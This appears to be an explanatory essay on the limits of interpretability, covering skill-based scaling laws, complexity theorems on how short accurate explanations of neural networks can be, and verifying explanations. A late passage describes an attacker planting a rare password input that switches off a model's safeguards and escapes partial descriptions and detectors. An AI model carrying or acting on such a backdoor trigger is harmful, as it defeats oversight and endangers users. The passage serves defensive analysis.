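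The cost of leaving out details depends on how quickly their importance falls off. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that prediction breaks up into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most useful ones first, and the k-th most useful helps with a share of predictions

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1).

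If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount whenever it applies, the removable loss left after the first K skills are learned is proportional to the sum of p_k over k > K, which falls as K^−α.

The same calculation applies to a researcher who describes a network's skills in order of usefulness. Halving the share that the description leaves unexplained takes 2^(1/α) times as many skills, which is twice as many at α = 1 and 1,024 times as many at α = 0.1. The formula for p_k gives these results:

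| α | Skills needed to halve the unexplained share | Unexplained after 10 skills | After 1,000 | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2 | 5.8% | 0.06% | 0.00006% |
| 0.339 | × 7.7 | 37% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | × 1,024 | 75% | 47% | 24% |
| 0.083 | × 4,200 | 78% | 54% | 30% |

The values 0.339 and 0.083 come from real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 in six models from Pythia, a family of open language models, after leaving out a seventh that didn't fit the trend. This is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. The later fit in Finzi and colleagues' table gives 0.339. Treating these exponents as values of α assumes that every skill takes up the same number of weights.

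A thousand skills leave 54% unexplained with the smaller exponent and 8% with the larger one. The estimates differ partly because Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss, while the later fit first subtracts the part that no model could remove. Only the removable part should follow the power law, which favours the larger exponent, though the amount to subtract is itself an estimate.

The theory also predicts that loss falls with more data at an exponent of α/(α + 1). An α of 0.339 gives 0.253, fairly near the fitted value of 0.285. Kaplan and colleagues' α of 0.076 gives 0.071, while they measured 0.095. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from several other studies and found them too messy to confirm or contradict the theory.

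### Whether natural skills separate

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on a task made up of 500 subtasks, each requiring a separate skill. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three binary digits contained an odd number of 1s. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. Networks learned each one fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly because it combined hundreds of these jumps.

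The results were less clear for language models. The loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at one model size, as it would if predicting them needed a single skill, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Either most predictions draw on several skills, or the skills are not separate units. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units. They add that skills may depend on one another, in which case a description could not simply list them.

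They also looked for the skills directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently, they worked out how each weight would have to change to improve the prediction, then grouped the tokens that needed similar changes. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. If skills follow the power law with α = 0.083, the size of the groups should fall off with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

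This agreement is weak evidence. An exponent of −1.24 would mean an α of 0.24, and halving the unexplained share would then take 18 times as many skills, rather than 4,200 times as many. When Michaud and colleagues tried the method on their artificial task, where the true exponent was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The method can find some recognisable skills, but it can't yet show how many skills there are in total.

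The unexplained share may fall much faster for one behaviour than for a whole network. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looked for sets of concepts that account for a vision model's outputs. Each image had thousands of possible explanations, but for most of the behaviours studied, ten or fewer explanations covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts usually covered more images than longer ones did.

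Parts of language models can have short descriptions too. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaced attention heads with short programs that predict which tokens each head draws on. The programs captured almost all of what up to 30–40% of the heads do. The remaining heads may need longer programs.

### Limits on accurate explanations

Two kinds of theorem limit short explanations. The first concerns how much error a shorter explanation must contain. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats both the network and its explanation as functions and measures each by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation significantly simpler than the network must give a different output for at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function and so have the same complexity.

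A description that is wrong on only one input may still be good enough. Suppose a network follows a short rule for every 1,000-bit input except one chosen at random. A complete description has to identify that input, which takes about 1,000 bits. A description that leaves it out is wrong in one case out of 2^1000, and no one would come across that case by chance. Rao concludes that no regulation can require unrestricted capability, explanations people can understand and negligible error together. The theorem proves only that some error remains, which is much weaker than that conclusion if "negligible" refers to average error.

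Arbitrary facts are harder to shorten. For a long table of random yes-or-no answers, the theory of lossy compression gives the length of the shortest description that gets a share δ of them wrong. As a fraction of the full table, it is

1 + δ log₂ δ + (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

At an error rate of 1%, the description is still 92% as long as the table. At 10% it is 53% as long, and at 25% it is 19%. Tolerating a few mistakes therefore saves very little if the facts really are random and equally important. (Rao states that even a description almost as long as the table must get a quarter of the answers wrong, but the proof works only up to about 18% of the table's length.)

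Natural data also contain regularities, and Rao's results for smooth functions are more encouraging. For these functions, halving the permitted error multiplies the required length of an explanation by at most roughly 2^d, where d is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. A low dimension therefore helps, as it does in Sharma and Kaplan's relation. Rao also argues that explaining a network near one input takes far less information than explaining it everywhere. This is clearly true if the neighbourhood is so small that one output value is enough. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof leaves out the information needed to store the different output values.

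Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add performance to the trade-off. They require an explanation from which a program could calculate the probability of every possible answer to any precision. Ignoring small terms, they prove that

average loss + average length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the answer, given the question.

The explanation has to be long if the right answers are complex and the network predicts them well, but it can be short if the answers are complex only because they are random, since the loss can then account for the complexity.

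The inequality sets a weak limit because an answer's complexity can't be much greater than its length. For a network that answers yes or no, the right-hand side is about one bit, so even a very short explanation can satisfy it. For a network that writes answers of 3,000 characters, the inequality never requires an explanation longer than about three kilobytes, which a person can easily read. It therefore doesn't show that a network of many gigabytes needs an explanation close to that size. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a network's behaviour that matter for its use, and they leave limits on partly faithful explanations to later work.

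### Explanations that stand alone

The second kind of theorem concerns everything an explanation needs to work by itself. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, considers explanations that take inputs, produce outputs and can be checked without access to the network. The full package must include any code that translates inputs and outputs, any rule for deciding where the explanation applies, corrections for the cases it gets wrong, and the evidence needed to check it. Anyone with an exact package can turn it into a program that reproduces the network's behaviour, so the package can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.

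Correcting an approximate explanation can take a lot of space. Suppose an explanation is wrong on 1% of a million inputs. If the errors are scattered at random, listing where they occur takes about 81,000 bits, not counting the correct answers. But if the errors all involve numbers above a certain size, a single line can identify them. This is why, according to the paper, approximate explanations save space only when their exceptions are simple to describe.

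The lower limit here is the length of the shortest program for the behaviour, which may be far shorter than the network. The theorem also applies to whatever behaviour the researcher chooses. A short program can close a quotation with the right kind of mark, even if the network that does this also stores thousands of unrelated facts. Rao's theorem likewise compares an explanation with the function it has to match, and that function can be much simpler when the inputs are restricted to one behaviour.

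Neither theorem rules out a short account that refers to the network for details. As with the phrase tables, a researcher could explain how a language model retrieves a capital city and leave the list of capitals in the weights. The account would be useless without the model, but most people who want to understand a model have access to it. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) takes a similar approach, counting part of a model as explained if someone can state a hypothesis about its behaviour that others can check.

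Checking a short description can still be difficult. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes an attempt to replace a circuit for quotation marks in GPT-2 with short programs. After further training, the model gave the right outputs, but it gave the same outputs when the researchers removed the programs. The rest of the model had learned to produce them without the programs, so the right outputs weren't evidence that the programs explained anything.

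Exhaustive checks also soon become impractical. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), an automatic solver took about 100 minutes to check one small program on inputs with a total length of seven. At length eight, it had not finished after eight hours, and the researchers ran the program on every input instead. The paper also examined two learned programs already written in Python, each more than 2,000 lines long. In the cases studied, both counted correctly but used the counts in a way that favoured a wrong answer. A description that said only that part of the program counts would have been true but would have left out the fault.

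### What the account is for

*Why We Care About Understanding* expresses the trade-off between accuracy and brevity as minimising L(D|M) + λL(M), where M is the explanation, D is the data and λ is the weight given to brevity. The right λ depends on the use. Someone who has to teach or remember an explanation needs a high λ, but it can be close to zero if the only goal is for a computer to make predictions.

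A partial account is enough to predict how a model's average loss will fall, or to change one of its behaviors. Researchers could make Claude 3.5 Haiku answer Sacramento instead of Austin without knowing how it recalls other capitals. An account of a single decision can also be short if occasional errors are acceptable. Suppose a bank approves every applicant whose income is above a limit unless more than 65 of 100 minor warning signs are present, and each sign is present half the time, independently of the others. The explanation "Your income is above the limit" is then wrong for only about one in 1,000 applicants above the limit. An explanation that is never wrong would also have to name 35 signs that are absent. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) notes that exact explanations can be too large for people to understand, and describes allowing a small probability of error as a remedy.

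A partial description of a model is not enough to rule out a behaviour. If a model gives a billion answers a day and the description covers 99.9% of them, it misses a million a day. The one exceptional input among 2^1000 would never come up by chance, but an attacker who had planted it as a password could use it to switch off the model's safeguards. The password takes very little space to describe, but a researcher who describes the model's most common behaviour first would never reach it.

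Average scores can hide such omissions. Before trying to replace the quotation-mark circuit, the researchers switched it off. GPT-2's average performance on ordinary text stayed within the limit they had set in advance, but its agreement with the original model on the quotation task fell to 94%.

Some of these uses might still be possible if people could tell when an input falls outside the short account. A system could then rely on the account for ordinary cases and send the rest to a person. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that the size of an exact explanation for a single prediction helps identify wrong predictions and inputs unlike the training data. This helps catch ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who plants a password can choose one that looks like any other input.
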